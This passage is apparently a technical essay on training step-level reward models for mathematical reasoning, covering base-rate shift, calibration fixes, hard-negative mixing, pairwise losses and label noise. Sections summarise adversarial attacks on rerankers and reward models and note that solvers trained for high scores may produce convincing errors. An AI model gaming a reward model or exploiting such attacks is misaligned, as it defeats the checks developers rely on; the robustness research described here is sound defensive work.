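Let π be the share of correct steps in real use, called the base rate, and π′ the share in training. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a step x is correct in real use are

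$$\frac{P(\text{correct}\mid x)}{P(\text{wrong}\mid x)}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{P(x\mid\text{correct})}{P(x\mid\text{wrong})}$$

The last factor compares how common such a step is among correct steps with how common it is among wrong ones. Copying wrong steps at random doesn't affect it. Only the first factor changes, from π/(1−π) to π′/(1−π′), so after taking logarithms

$$\text{learned log-odds}=\text{true log-odds}+\log\frac{\pi'}{1-\pi'}-\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

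"True" here means the best estimate the scorer could make in real use from what it can detect in a step. With π = 0.9 and π′ = 0.5, the offset is log 1 − log 9 ≈ −2.2 for every step.

| True probability that the step is correct | Score after training on half negatives |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.92 |
| 0.97 | 0.78 |
| 0.95 | 0.68 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.31 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 |

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved an equivalent formula under the assumption that only the base rate changes, while the mix of steps within the correct and wrong classes stays the same. Harvesting deliberately breaks this assumption by adding convincing errors instead of random ones. The formula therefore accounts only for the damage caused by the number of negatives.

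### What the shift changes

The shift makes the scores miscalibrated. In the example, steps scored 0.78 are correct 97% of the time. The shift also lowers recall at any fixed threshold. With a cut-off of 0.5, the scorer rejects every step whose true probability of being correct is below 0.90.

The number of valid steps rejected as a result depends on how well the scorer separates correct steps from wrong ones. We can illustrate the scale with a simple model in which the logarithm of the last factor in Bayes' rule follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, centred on +2 for correct steps and −2 for wrong ones. This scorer ranks a random correct step above a random wrong one 92% of the time. The table gives its calculated error rates at a threshold of 0.5 when 90% of steps in real use are correct.

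| Correct steps in training (%) | False rejection (%) | False acceptance (%) | Mistakes per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1.8 | 53.9 | 70 |
| 70 | 7.7 | 28.2 | 98 |
| 50 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 159 |
| 30 | 28.2 | 7.7 | 262 |

Lowering the share of correct steps from 90% to 50% multiplies false rejections by almost nine and more than doubles total mistakes. A developer who looked only at false acceptances would see a large improvement.

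Adding the same constant to every log-odds doesn't change the ranking of single steps, so the 92% figure holds in every row. The ranking of whole solutions can change if the developer multiplies step scores together. Lowering the threshold recovers all the lost recall. With a threshold of 0.1 instead of 0.5, the scorer trained with half negatives makes the same decisions as the scorer in the first row.

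This suggests a quick check after a round of harvesting. If recall at the usual threshold has fallen but the model ranks steps on a fixed, representative test set as well as before, a shifted base rate is enough to explain the drop in recall.

### Balancing as a choice about costs

Developers often balance their classes because balance seems fair or safe. Elkan's paper shows that balancing amounts to a decision about costs. If a false acceptance costs A and a false rejection costs R, and correct decisions cost nothing, the cheapest policy is to accept a step when its true probability is at least

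$$p^{*}=\frac{A}{A+R}$$

Elkan then proved that a developer who keeps the usual threshold of 0.5 can get the same policy by multiplying the number of negatives by p\*/(1−p\*), which equals A/R. Multiplying the negatives by nine is therefore right if one false acceptance does as much harm as nine false rejections. Doubling them implies a ratio of two to one and a threshold of 0.67.

Agrawal and colleagues consider false acceptance much worse than false rejection, and they recommend rebalancing step labels to reduce it. That position is coherent, but a developer who rebalances without deciding how to weigh the two errors gets whatever weighting the label counts imply. After rebalancing, the scores are also no longer probabilities, which matters to anyone who multiplies them or uses them as rewards. Elkan recommended training on the original data and setting the decision threshold according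 to how bad each error is, and that advice is just as sensible for step scorers.

Models that predict a patient's risk often deal with rare outcomes, and researchers often balance the training data to compensate. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) tested such corrections with logistic regression and recommended against them because they made calibration much worse. The formula above gives the direction of the error. Balancing makes the rare class look more common than it is, so a clinical model overstates the risk of disease, and a step scorer overstates the risk of a mistake. Logistic regression is much simpler than a PRM, but the base-rate argument doesn't depend on the kind of model.

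### Four ways to undo the shift

A developer with too many negatives can discard some of them, repeat the positives, weight the loss or correct the scores after training. The table shows each option for 50,000 positives and 50,000 negatives when 90% of steps in real use are correct.

| Remedy | What the developer does | Steps per pass through the data |
|---|---|---|
| Down-sample negatives | Keep a random 5,556 negatives | 55,556 |
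| Up-sample positives | Use each positive nine times | 500,000 |
| Weight the loss | Multiply the loss by 1.8 on positives and 0.2 on negatives | 100,000 |
| Correct the offset | Train on everything, then add 2.2 to every log-odds | 100,000 |

With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, all four lead to the same scores. Take a group of indistinguishable steps of which a share p′ are positive in training, and let the weights be w₊ for positives and w₋ for negatives. The average loss on the group is

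$$-\,w_{+}\,p'\log r-w_{-}(1-p')\log(1-r)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives

$$\frac{r}{1-r}=\frac{w_{+}}{w_{-}}\cdot\frac{p'}{1-p'}$$

The ratio of the weights is nine, so weighting multiplies the odds of every score by nine. Adding log 9, or 2.2, to the log-odds has the same effect, and either method raises the score of the step that had fallen to 0.78 back to 0.97. Down-sampling and up-sampling change the class counts by the same ratio.

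The offset correction is easy to apply to a PRM and needs no retraining. In Wang and colleagues' inference code for their Athena scorer, the model produces one raw output (a logit) for a "+" token and another for a "−" token, and a softmax converts the two into a score. Adding 2.2 to the "+" logit before the softmax applies the whole correction.

*Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* (Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues, 2020) develops this idea for image classifiers with many classes, some very rare. The first method subtracts the logarithm of each class's training frequency from its logit after training. The second adds it to the logit inside the loss, then leaves it out when the model makes predictions. Menon and colleagues note that the first method has long been standard for data in which researchers have deliberately over-sampled one class.

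Menon and colleagues had a different goal, though, and a PRM developer who copied their recipe unchanged could cause the over-rejection it is supposed to fix. They wanted to minimise the average of the error rates on each class, which treats all classes as equally common. In PRM800K, about 88% of labels are positive if neutral counts as positive. Subtracting the log frequencies would lower every log-odds by about 2.0, so a step scored 0.88 would drop to 0.50. To recover real probabilities, the developer has to adjust the scores from the share of positives in training to the share in real use, not to an even split.

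### Why the remedies differ in practice

The four methods differ when the training set is finite, as real ones are. Down-sampling in the example above discards 44,444 negatives. If these were harvested and labelled by humans, they were probably the most expensive part of the data. Repeating the positives keeps all the data but makes each pass five times as long, and the model may memorise the repeated steps.

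Loss weights have little effect when a model can separate the classes completely. One reason, according to Menon and colleagues, is that such a model can fit every training label perfectly, so the loss on each step is zero, and multiplying zero by 1.8 or 0.2 makes no difference. A PRM with billions of parameters could come close to this if it is trained repeatedly on a few thousand solutions, but is less likely to after one brief pass over a large, noisy dataset.

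Alternatively, Menon and colleagues propose putting the offset into the loss. In the running example, the developer would subtract 2.2 from the log-odds during training but not in use. A valid step then needs a log-odds 2.2 higher to get the same loss, so training pushes its log-odds up. For convex losses, which have no separate local minima, this should give the same result as a correction after training. Menon and colleagues expect the two to differ for neural networks, because the extra term can lead training to a different solution.

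Correcting the base rate after training is the natural first choice because it keeps all the data and doesn't change the training run. It may even work better than collecting representative data. In the example, only 1,000 of 10,000 representative steps are wrong, and a scorer may learn more about errors from a balanced set with 5,000 wrong steps. The developer can train on the balanced set, which may improve the ranking, and then correct the base rate. This is an inference from the derivation and has not been tested on PRMs.

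The correction works only if the log-odds are on the right scale. Neural networks are often overconfident, and Menon and colleagues advise calibrating the outputs first or tuning the size of the correction. Suppose a scorer trained on half negatives gives log-odds that are double what they should be. For a step with a true 0.70 probability of being valid, it gives −2.70 instead of −1.35. Adding the correction of 2.2 raises this only to −0.50, a score of 0.38, so the scorer still rejects a step that is more likely right than wrong.

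A second difficulty is that the scorer's effective base rate may not match the label counts. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) addresses this in image classification by using the model's own average prediction for each class instead of the class's share of the training labels. This adjustment improved accuracy in all 12 published results to which it was applied, by 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points.

The PRISM experiments suggest that the gap could be much larger for a PRM that starts from an existing scorer. In the control run with the standard loss, half the labels were negative if Agrawal and colleagues used both steps of every pair. About 86% of steps in PRMBench are correct, so a scorer that had fully absorbed that 50% base rate would have log-odds about 1.8 too low for the benchmark. Yet the retrained scorer still accepted two-thirds of wrong steps, so it probably had not fully absorbed that rate.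 A developer who trusted the label counts and added 1.8 to its log-odds would in effect lower the threshold from 0.50 to 0.14, making an already lenient scorer far more lenient.

This run is also the most direct PRM evidence on the base-rate effect. False rejection rose by 1.7 points, far less than the 14-point drop in recall that the simple model predicts when the share of correct steps falls from 90% to 50%. The derivation assumes that training continues until the scores fit the new mix, and a modest amount of retraining may stop well short of that. The lookahead negatives also changed the kinds of wrong steps in the training data, as well as their number.

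Developers can also correct the same imbalance twice, for instance by weighting the loss and then adding the offset. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) tests a double correction on a set of images in which the most common class has 100 times as many examples as the rarest. Sampling the classes equally gave 45.8% accuracy, logit adjustment gave 47.2%, and using both gave 45.0%. On the common classes, accuracy was 64.3% with equal sampling, 62.4% with logit adjustment, and 48.7% with both. In the running example, a double correction would give a score of 0.90 to a step with an even chance of being wrong.

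### Which base rate to correct to

Every version of the correction needs a value for π, but no single value fits every solver. A strong solver makes fewer mistakes than a weak one, so a scorer corrected for the weak solver will be too strict with the strong one. If 98% of a solver's steps are correct and the scorer was trained on data with 79% positives, a step with a true probability of 0.90 gets a score of 0.41. A training set can therefore be mostly positive and still contain too many negatives for the solver being scored.

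You can't always read the share of correct steps from the labels either. Wang and colleagues report 81% positive labels in one automatically labelled dataset and 79% in a smaller, filtered one. When they used a reasoning model to finish the solutions, more than 98% of steps were labelled correct, because the model usually recovered from earlier mistakes and reached the right answer. Scores corrected to a 98% base rate would therefore estimate whether a capable model can still reach the right answer after a step, rather than whether the step itself is correct.

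The safest way to estimate π is to have people carefully label a small random sample of steps from the intended solver. A developer without these labels can guess a base rate, correct the scores for that guess, use the average corrected score as the next guess, and repeat until the value settles. This works only if the scores are calibrated for the training mix and the distribution of steps within each class is the same as in training.

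The hardest assumption to defend is that the mix of steps within each class is the same in training and in use. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out that logit adjustment depends on this assumption and that it can fail for image classes with few examples. When it fails, the correction must also account for how much more or less common each step has become within its class. Nobody has a practical way to calculate that for free-form reasoning, so an offset can correct for adding extra negatives but not for choosing unusual ones.

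### Rebalancing in published step scorers

PRM developers rebalance their data, usually toward more negatives. For *PSPO*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained a step scorer for reasoning about quantities in text. Their annotators marked 20,664 steps as positive, 3,436 as neutral and 10,110 as negative. The researchers held that a robust reward model needs balanced labels, so they repeated the neutral and negative steps two to three times. The final set had 16,587 positive, 11,072 neutral and 16,236 negative steps.

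The same arithmetic works with three classes. Rebalancing made negatives about twice as common relative to positives, and neutral steps about four times as common. Suppose a step has an 80% chance of being positive at the original proportions, and a 10% chance of each of the others. A scorer that fits the new set perfectly gives it a positive probability of 0.80/(0.80 + 0.20 + 0.40), or 0.57. Li and colleagues use this probability directly as the step's reward, so the reward in reinforcement learning drops by the same amount. Their ablations test the shape of the reward but not the balance of the labels, so it is unknown whether rebalancing helped or hurt their system.

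Wang and colleagues varied the balance by copying the training solutions that contained errors, then measured how well the resulting scorer chose among eight answers on MathVista. Accuracy was 74.8% without copying, 75.2% when each flawed solution was used two or five times, and 74.9% when it was used ten times. They concluded that slight up-sampling helps and used a factor of two in their other experiments. On WeMath, which also tests mathematics with images, the same change raised the score from 46.2 to 46.4.

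These differences are too small to support that conclusion. MathVista has 1,000 problems, so 0.4 points is four problems. If two scorers differed in success on only 50 of them, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.7 points. The figures are averages over five runs, which removes some of the noise but not the noise from the choice of problems, and the paper gives no error bars. At most, the results support the claim that heavy copying of flawed solutions did no great harm to best-of-eight selection.

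The copying also shifted the label balance less than a factor of ten might suggest, because copying a flawed solution duplicates its correct steps too. If half the steps in the flawed solutions were wrong, using each solution twice would have raised the share of negatives from 21% to 30%, and using each ten times would have raised it to 44%.

More importantly, this test could not have detected a pure base-rate shift of any size. Wang and colleagues rated each solution by its lowest step score, and adding the same constant to every step's log-odds can't change which solution has the highest minimum. The flat results match the derivation, but they would be just as flat if the scorer trained on ten copies rejected a quarter of all valid steps at a threshold of 0.5. A better test would have compared the four versions on VisualProcessBench, where the same team tested its finished scorer on individual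 steps, and reported separate error rates for correct and incorrect steps.

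## Negatives that lie close to valid steps: negative mixing, curricula and pairwise losses

Harvesting changes both the number and the kind of errors a scorer is trained on. Harvested errors resemble valid steps, so a scorer can reduce its loss on them by lowering the scores of all similar steps, including valid ones. This can happen even when every label is correct and there are equal numbers of valid and invalid steps.

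### Valid steps and errors that look alike

Suppose a scorer can detect only whether a step looks convincing. In this invented example, 20% of correct steps look convincing, as do 10% of ordinary errors and 80% of harvested errors. The training set has equal numbers of correct and wrong steps.

With ordinary errors, every 20 convincing correct steps come with 10 convincing wrong ones, so the best score for a convincing step is 20/30, or 0.67. With harvested errors, the same 20 correct steps come with 80 convincing wrong ones, so the best score falls to 0.20. The last two columns of the table add 2.2 to each log-odds to correct for the base rate in real use, where 90% of steps are correct.

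| Negatives in training | Convincing steps | Other steps | Convincing, corrected | Other, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Half ordinary, half harvested | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Harvested | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.97 |

If the errors in real use are ordinary ones, the first row gives the true probabilities. The scorer trained on harvested errors then scores convincing steps too low and all others too high. The inflated scores are easy to overlook, but they matter because 90% of ordinary errors are in the group whose score rose from 0.89 to 0.97.

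No single offset can repair these scores. In the balanced data, the log-odds of convincing steps need to rise by 2.1 and those of other steps need to fall by 1.5. More generally, if correct steps are distributed in the same way in training and in use,

$$\text{learned log-odds}(x)=\text{true log-odds}(x)+\text{base-rate offset}-\log\frac{q(x\mid\text{wrong})}{p(x\mid\text{wrong})}$$

where q describes the errors in training and p the errors in use. The last term differs from step to step. It lowers the score wherever harvesting has made errors more common and raises it wherever harvesting has made them rarer.

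A new threshold doesn't help either, because the ranking has reversed. In real use, convincing steps are correct slightly more often than other steps, but the scorer trained on harvested errors ranks them lower. With 900 correct steps and 100 ordinary errors, using that ranking to reject the convincing steps would reject 180 valid steps and catch 10 errors.

The same policy makes more sense if the errors in use resemble the harvested ones, because it then catches 80 of the 100. The last row of the table gives the true probabilities for that case. Solvers trained to get high scores may well produce errors like these harvested ones, so a low score for a convincing step isn't always a mistake.

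The example also assumes that the scorer never learns to tell convincing errors from convincing valid steps, although harvesting is meant to teach it that distinction. If it learned to recognise three-quarters of the convincing harvested errors without misjudging any valid step, 20 errors would remain mixed with the 20 valid steps, and the steps in this mixture would score 0.50 instead of 0.20. The damage depends on how much overlap remains after training. The small image verifier that Ma and colleagues trained on fixed features could do little to reduce the overlap, which fits its severe loss of recall when they used only harder negatives.

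### Choosing the mix

Negative mixing keeps ordinary errors in the training set so that training still covers the region where most errors occur. In the example, convincing steps rank above other steps only when harvested errors make up less than one-seventh of the negatives. At exactly one-seventh, both groups score 0.50, and a half-and-half mix is well above that threshold.

The one-seventh figure applies only to these invented numbers, but in general, the proportions of training negatives should match those of the errors that occur in use if the scores are to be accurate. A developer can still train on many harvested errors and use loss weights to restore those proportions. If half the training negatives are harvested but only 10% of errors in use are of that kind, weights of 0.2 on harvested negatives and 1.8 on ordinary ones give scores of 0.54 for convincing steps and 0.49 for others.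 This follows from the derivation, but none of the PRM experiments discussed here tests it.

In the 80/20 recipe from their simulation, Lightman and colleagues chose both the 80% and the 20% for being convincing. Neither part was a random sample, so the recipe did nothing specific to keep the scorer training on ordinary errors.

The remaining 20% may have helped in another way. Many of those solutions probably had right answers, since wrong ones had already been removed from the top of the ranking. They would have supplied more convincing valid steps, beyond those at the start of the wrong-answer solutions. If these steps raised the share of positives that were convincing in the example from 20% to 40%, the score of a convincing step after harvested-only training would rise from 0.20 to 0.33. Adding valid steps that resemble the harvested errors may therefore protect recall as well as adding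 ordinary errors does, and possibly better.

For the human-labelled data, the OpenAI team occasionally added correct solutions by hand. These, along with some correct solutions that the answer checker had misgraded, brought the share of solutions ending in a correct answer to 13.2% in the main phase of collection. The team did not report comparing different proportions in either the human data or the simulation, so the 80/20 split is reasonable but has not been shown to be optimal.

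"Let's Verify Step by Step" tried one mixture for its outcome reward model, combining the PRM800K solutions with uniformly sampled ones, but this did not improve performance. The result offers little guidance for a PRM, because an outcome model gets one label for a whole solution and can't learn where a convincing error begins.

### Evidence from retrieval and preference training

A similar choice arises in training search systems. A dense retriever turns queries and passages into vectors and ranks passages by their similarity to the query. Its easy negatives are often "in-batch" ones, passages that belong to other queries in the same training batch. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) trّains a retriever with seven negative passages chosen for each query and no in-batch negatives, citing earlier work that found in-batch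 negatives unnecessary at this stage of training.

This seems to count against mixing in easy negatives, but their starting model had already been through contrastive pretraining, in which a model learns to match related texts and separate unrelated ones, so it had probably learned the easy distinctions. A PRM developer is in a similar position when retraining an existing scorer, but not when starting from a plain language model. A retriever also only needs to rank texts correctly, so a drop in all its scores would do no harm.

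Tamber and colleagues provide more useful evidence on mixing different kinds of hard examples. They trained rerankers to resist several attacks. Rerankers are models that process a query and a passage together and score the match. Some attacks insert unrelated text, and others make small edits to characters or words. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded and the ranking quality on ordinary queries (NDCG@10, averaged over 12 test sets).

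| Reranker training | Inserted sentence succeeds (%) | Simple edits succeed (%) | Ranking quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 21.1 | 94.2 | 61.5 |
| Against inserted text | 0.2 | 96.2 | 61.9 |
| Against simple edits | 23.0 | 75.6 | 62.1 |
| Combined | 0.3 | 80.8 | 62.4 |

Training against one attack left the reranker slightly more vulnerable to the other, which resembles the leniency in the example, though the differences are only about two points. Combining the two kinds of training protected against both attacks without worsening ordinary ranking. All these models also kept their ordinary training loss, so none was trained on adversarial examples alone.

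Lu, Zhu and Yu (2026) claim in *Hard Negative Sample–Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models* that mined hard negatives work better than randomly chosen ones for training small models to solve mathematics problems. They use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the solver itself to prefer one solution over another. They also gave more weight to the mined pairs they judged more informative, so some of the benefit may come from the weighting. Because the method doesn't train a step scorer, the result doesn't bear directly on false rejection.

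### Replaying earlier errors

When a developer harvests errors repeatedly, the training mix also has to include errors from earlier rounds. Suppose the first round finds mostly sign mistakes, the scorer learns to catch them, and the second round then finds mostly counting mistakes. If the developer trains only on the new errors, the scores of sign mistakes can drift upward until a later round finds those mistakes again, and the scorer can cycle between the two weaknesses.

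Replay puts older errors back into each round, as APRM does with negatives from earlier versions of its generator. Juneja and colleagues don't report the ratio of new to old negatives, and their main ablation keeps replay throughout.

That ablation also tests two other devices meant to stabilise training. One is an entropy bonus, which rewards both the generator and the PRM for keeping their outputs varied. The other is an optimiser that uses the previous gradient as well as the current one, which is meant to damp the cycles that arise when two models train against each other. With GPT-OSS-20B as the solver, accuracy on MATH fell from 91.0% to 86.4% without the entropy bonus, to 84.6% without the special optimiser, and to 83.6% without either. Stable training mattered in this system, but we can't tell from solver accuracy whether the less stable PRMs rejected more valid steps or accepted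 more wrong ones.

Replay alone may not be enough. Lightman and colleagues reported unstable retraining even though they used all the data labelled so far, which is the simplest form of replay. But the selector chose the data for a second model, so the instability could have come from the choice of solutions as well as from forgetting. They still expected some form of repeated retraining to help, but said they had no concrete evidence for it.

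Replay can also preserve a bias. If every round adds errors that look like valid steps but no new valid steps, the pool becomes more lopsided. In the example, a pool built entirely from such errors gives convincing steps a score of 0.20, however many rounds contributed to it. Developers who replay old negatives should therefore add matching valid steps and check recall on the same set after each round.

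### Ordering pairs by difficulty

A curriculum orders the training data, usually from easy to hard, in the hope that the scorer will learn clear distinctions first and use them to interpret subtle ones. PRISM's four rounds, ordered by score gap, differed greatly in size. The first had 75,000 pairs with gaps above 0.5, so the original scorer already separated more than half of all the pairs widely. The last had only 10,000 pairs, with gaps of 0.1 to 0.2.

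The order seems to have made little difference. On 12,000 pairs, training in rounds instead of all at once barely changed either error rate. Agrawal and colleagues don't report this comparison for the full 132,000 pairs, where a curriculum might matter more.

They tried other boundaries between rounds and found the final performance consistent, but the error rates along the way varied. In the run already described round by round, the scorer reached 62.4% false acceptance and 6.3% false rejection after two rounds. In another, it reached 61.3% false acceptance and 9.2% false rejection after one round. The two runs accepted wrong steps at almost the same rate, but the second rejected valid steps nearly 50% more often. Without repeated runs, nobody can tell how much of that difference comes from the boundaries rather than noise.

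The decision to discard pairs in which the wrong step scores higher may have mattered more than the order. We can see why by pairing valid steps with harvested errors at random in the overlap example, using the scorer trained on ordinary errors:

| Valid step | Wrong step | Share of pairs (%) | Existing score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing | Convincing | 16 | 0 |
| Convincing | Other | 4 | 0.20 |
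| Other | Convincing | 64 | −0.20 |
| Other | Other | 16 | 0 |

PRISM's rules would discard the 64% of pairs with a negative gap, and the minimum gap of 0.1 would remove the ties, leaving only the 4% that agree with the existing ranking. This keeps convincing errors from lowering the scores of convincing valid steps, but only by removing almost everything the model was supposed to learn from the harvested pairs. Some of the discarded pairs may be mislabeled, and dropping those would help.

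The ReasonEval-7B run trained on pairs with gaps below 0.1 in its last round. That round raised false rejection by 3.7 points without improving PRMScore. This is consistent with the closest pairs reducing recall the most, but the increase could also reflect their position after three other rounds of training.

### What a pairwise loss leaves free

Agrawal and colleagues argue that the choice of loss can protect recall. Let s⁺ be the score of the valid step in a pair and s⁻ the score of the wrong one. Their pairwise loss is

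$$L_{\text{pair}}=-\log\sigma(s^{+}-s^{-}),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

and the standard cross-entropy on the same pair is

$$L_{\text{CE}}=-\log s^{+}-\log(1-s^{-})$$

The pairwise loss depends only on the gap. Here are three pairs with a gap of 0.05:

| Valid step | Wrong step | Pairwise loss | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.850 | 0.800 | 0.67 | 1.77 |
| 0.525 | 0.475 | 0.67 | 1.29 |
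| 0.250 | 0.200 | 0.67 | 1.61 |

Cross-entropy is lowest for the middle pair. To show why, Agrawal and colleagues rewrite both losses using the average of the two scores, a, and the gap, m. The derivative of the pairwise loss with respect to a is zero, while for cross-entropy it is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{CE}}}{\partial a}=-\frac{1}{a+m/2}+\frac{1}{1-a+m/2}$$

which is zero only when a is 0.5. For the first pair it is +3.8, so cross-entropy strongly favours lowering both scores.

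The pairwise loss has the clearest advantage on pairs that the scorer can't separate at all. If both steps always get the same score, cross-entropy is lowest when that score is 0.5, so it pushes a valid step at 0.9 down along with the invalid one. The pairwise loss stays at 0.69 whatever the shared score is, so the valid step can remain at 0.9.

But because the pairwise loss doesn't depend on the common level of the two scores, it doesn't stop that level from falling. In the last row of the table, both steps score below a threshold of 0.5, yet the loss is no higher than in the first row. The gap can even widen while recall falls. If the scores of a valid step and its negative drop from 0.95 and 0.75 to 0.45 and 0.10, the gap grows from 0.20 to 0.35, but the scorer now rejects the valid step.

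There is also reason to expect scores to fall overall when the scorer starts out lenient, because lowering them all can reduce the pairwise loss. Agrawal and colleagues treat scores as probabilities between 0 and 1, but a network usually produces log-odds first and converts them. If a valid step scores 0.95 and a wrong one 0.75, lowering the log-odds of both by 2 changes the scores to 0.72 and 0.29. The gap more than doubles and the pairwise loss falls from 0.60 to 0.50, even though the scorer is no better at telling valid steps from wrong ones. The same shift applied to all steps would push every valid step that had scored below 0.88 under a threshold of 0.5. If the training code compares log-odds instead, a shared shift leaves the loss unchanged, and the overall level of the scores can drift in either direction.

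A pairwise loss doesn't correct the reversed ranking in the overlap example either. Without PRISM's filter, a convincing error is paired with an unconvincing valid step 16 times as often as the reverse. A pairwise loss on log-odds would therefore place convincing steps below unconvincing ones by log 16, or 2.8. Cross-entropy produces the same difference, since 0.20 and 0.80 are 2.8 apart in log-odds. Changing the loss can remove the pull on the common level, but the ranking still depends on which errors are in the data.

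### The claim about recall

Agrawal and colleagues claim that a wider gap opens up a range of thresholds at which false acceptance falls without any increase in false rejection. They add the condition that the average of the two scores must not rise at the same time. That condition guards against false acceptance. To guard against false rejection, the average must not fall either, because

$$s^{+}<\tau\quad\text{exactly when}\quad m<2(\tau-a)$$

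where τ is the threshold. When a goes down, the gap needed to keep the valid step above the threshold goes up.

They also prove that, at any given recall, a scorer trained with the pairwise loss accepts no more wrong steps than one trained with cross-entropy. The proof assumes that, compared with cross-entropy, pairwise training raises the scores of valid steps and lowers those of wrong steps by the same fixed amount. The result follows almost directly from this assumption. They support the assumption with a plot of scores, but the plot covers only wrong steps.

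The PRISM paper's own error rates are evidence against its claim about valid steps. When trained on 132,000 pairs, PRISM rejected about twice as many correct steps at the default threshold as the scorer trained with cross-entropy. If PRISM had raised the scores of all valid steps, it should have rejected fewer of them. PRISM also used a curriculum, but the curriculum had almost no effect on false rejection in the smaller run. The theorem's conclusion could still be true, because it compares the losses at equal recall instead of at a fixed threshold.

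In the paper's fairest comparison, Agrawal and colleagues trained the same scorer with each loss on identical data. False acceptance was 69.3% before retraining, 67.3% with cross-entropy and 61.8% with the pairwise loss. They don't give the false rejection rates for these runs, so the comparison can't show whether the pairwise loss preserved recall or just made the scorer stricter.

The threshold curves support the narrower claim that PRISM improved on the original scorer's trade-off. They don't include a scorer retrained with cross-entropy on the same pairs, so the improvement could come from the extra data as much as from the loss. In a separate simulation, Agrawal and colleagues trained two identical networks on the same pairs and found that the one trained with the pairwise loss ranked close pairs more accurately. This is good evidence that the loss helps a network learn rankings, but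 ranking accuracy doesn't measure recall.

A pairwise loss depends only on the differences between scores, so it doesn't fix their overall level. Developers who use one should therefore choose a new threshold on labelled steps after training, and shouldn't read the scores as probabilities. Another option is to add a loss term that keeps the scores of known valid steps from shifting, as Shihab and Afrin did for clean solutions. Adding cross-entropy on a representative sample would serve the same purpose, though the PRISM experiments don't combine the two losses in this way.

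### Stronger adversarial training

If convincing negatives inevitably damaged a scorer, stronger adversarial training should do more damage. Tamber and colleagues tested weak, medium and strong versions on retrievers, rerankers and reward models that score whole responses. For most attacks, they altered a text and penalised the model if the altered text scored higher than the original:

$$L_{\text{adv}}=w\,\big[\max(0,\;s_{\text{altered}}-s_{\text{original}})\big]^2$$

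The weight w sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is gentler than labelling the altered text as wrong, because it disappears once the altered text scores no higher than the original. PRISM's loss, by contrast, keeps pushing the two scores apart even when they are already ranked correctly.

The table gives results for a 3-billion-parameter reward model. Each pair of columns shows how often the attack used in training succeeded and how often the model scored the better response higher on two ordinary benchmarks. HotFlip uses the model's gradients to choose which tokens to replace.

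| Strength | Simple edits: attacks succeed (%) | Accuracy (%) | HotFlip: attacks succeed (%) | Accuracy (%) | Inserted sentence: attacks succeed (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3 | 63.3 | 95.3 | 63.3 | 2.33 | 63.3 |
| Weak | 87.3 | 62.7 | 93.7 | 62.7 | 0.35 | 63.5 |
| Medium | 67.0 | 63.0 | 68.3 | 63.2 | 0.03 | 63.4 |
| Strong | 29.7 | 63.6 | 42.0 | 62.8 | 0.02 | 64.3 |

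Robustness improved greatly, while ordinary accuracy stayed within about a point of where it started and showed no sign of a steady decline as adversarial training got stronger. The researchers chose the training strengths partly by loss on held-out ordinary data, aiming for settings that beat the model without adversarial training, so the study was unlikely to include a strength that ruined ordinary performance. The benchmark accuracies are better evidence because they played no part in that choice.

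The benefits carried over to reinforcement learning. Tamber and colleagues trained one 8-billion-parameter language model with rewards from an adversarially trained reward model and another with rewards from the ordinary version. A language model judge preferred the first model's responses in about 46% of comparisons and the second's in 39% to 43%, depending on the settings. Medium and strong adversarial training gave no significant difference in this test.

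Average performance can still improve when performance on particular kinds of input gets worse. One method of adversarial training perturbs the numerical representation of each token instead of changing the words. When the retriever was trained with this method at its strongest setting, its average ranking quality rose from 57.0 to 57.3, but its score on Natural Questions, one of the 12 test sets, fell from 51.6 to 42.5. The training data included material from Natural Questions, so unfamiliarity can't easily explain the drop.

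These models only have to rank texts, so an equal drop in all their scores would not change any figure in the table. Their adversarial examples also resemble good text much less than hard negatives in mathematics resemble valid steps. Simple edits and HotFlip often produce garbled sentences, which a model can learn to score low without also lowering its scores for normal writing. In algebra, by contrast, a wrong step may differ from a valid one by a single minus sign.

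## Valid steps labelled as errors

The harvested errors in the examples so far were all real. But labellers sometimes mark a valid step as wrong, and searching for highly rated steps with negative labels is a very efficient way to find those mistakes. Mislabelled negatives are harder to deal with than convincing errors, because a scorer can only fit them by rejecting valid steps, so better mathematical judgment doesn't help.

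### How harvesting concentrates label mistakes

Suppose a developer collects 10,000 steps that the current scorer rates above 0.9, and 95% of them are valid. A good labeller that catches 95% of errors and wrongly flags only 3% of valid steps would flag 475 of the 500 wrong steps and 285 of the 9,500 valid ones. If the developer uses all 760 flagged steps as negatives, 37.5% of those negatives are valid steps.

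The same labeller does much better on ordinary steps. If 86% of those are correct, only 16% of the steps it flags are valid. The general rule is

$$\frac{\text{valid steps harvested}}{\text{real errors harvested}}=\frac{v}{1-v}\cdot\frac{f}{c}$$

where v is the valid share of the highly rated steps, f is the share of valid steps that the labeller flags, and c is the share of real errors that it catches. A better scorer gives high ratings to fewer real errors, so v rises while f and c stay the same. When v reaches 98%, valid steps make up 61% of the harvest, and at 99% they make up 76%.

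Repeated rounds have this effect. In the next table, the developer collects new steps in each round, and each round halves the number of real errors that score above 0.9.

| Round | Real errors harvested | Valid steps harvested | Valid share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 475 | 285 | 37.5 |
| 2 | 238 | 285 | 55 |
| 3 | 119 | 285 | 71 |
| 4 | 59 | 285 | 83 |

If the developer keeps everything, 56% of the negatives after four rounds are valid steps.

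The table is based on the assumption that the labeller's mistakes are random. If the labeller always flags the same kind of valid step as an error, the scorer can learn to reject that kind too. Those steps then score below 0.9 and drop out of later harvests, which look cleaner only because the scorer now makes the same mistakes as the labeller.

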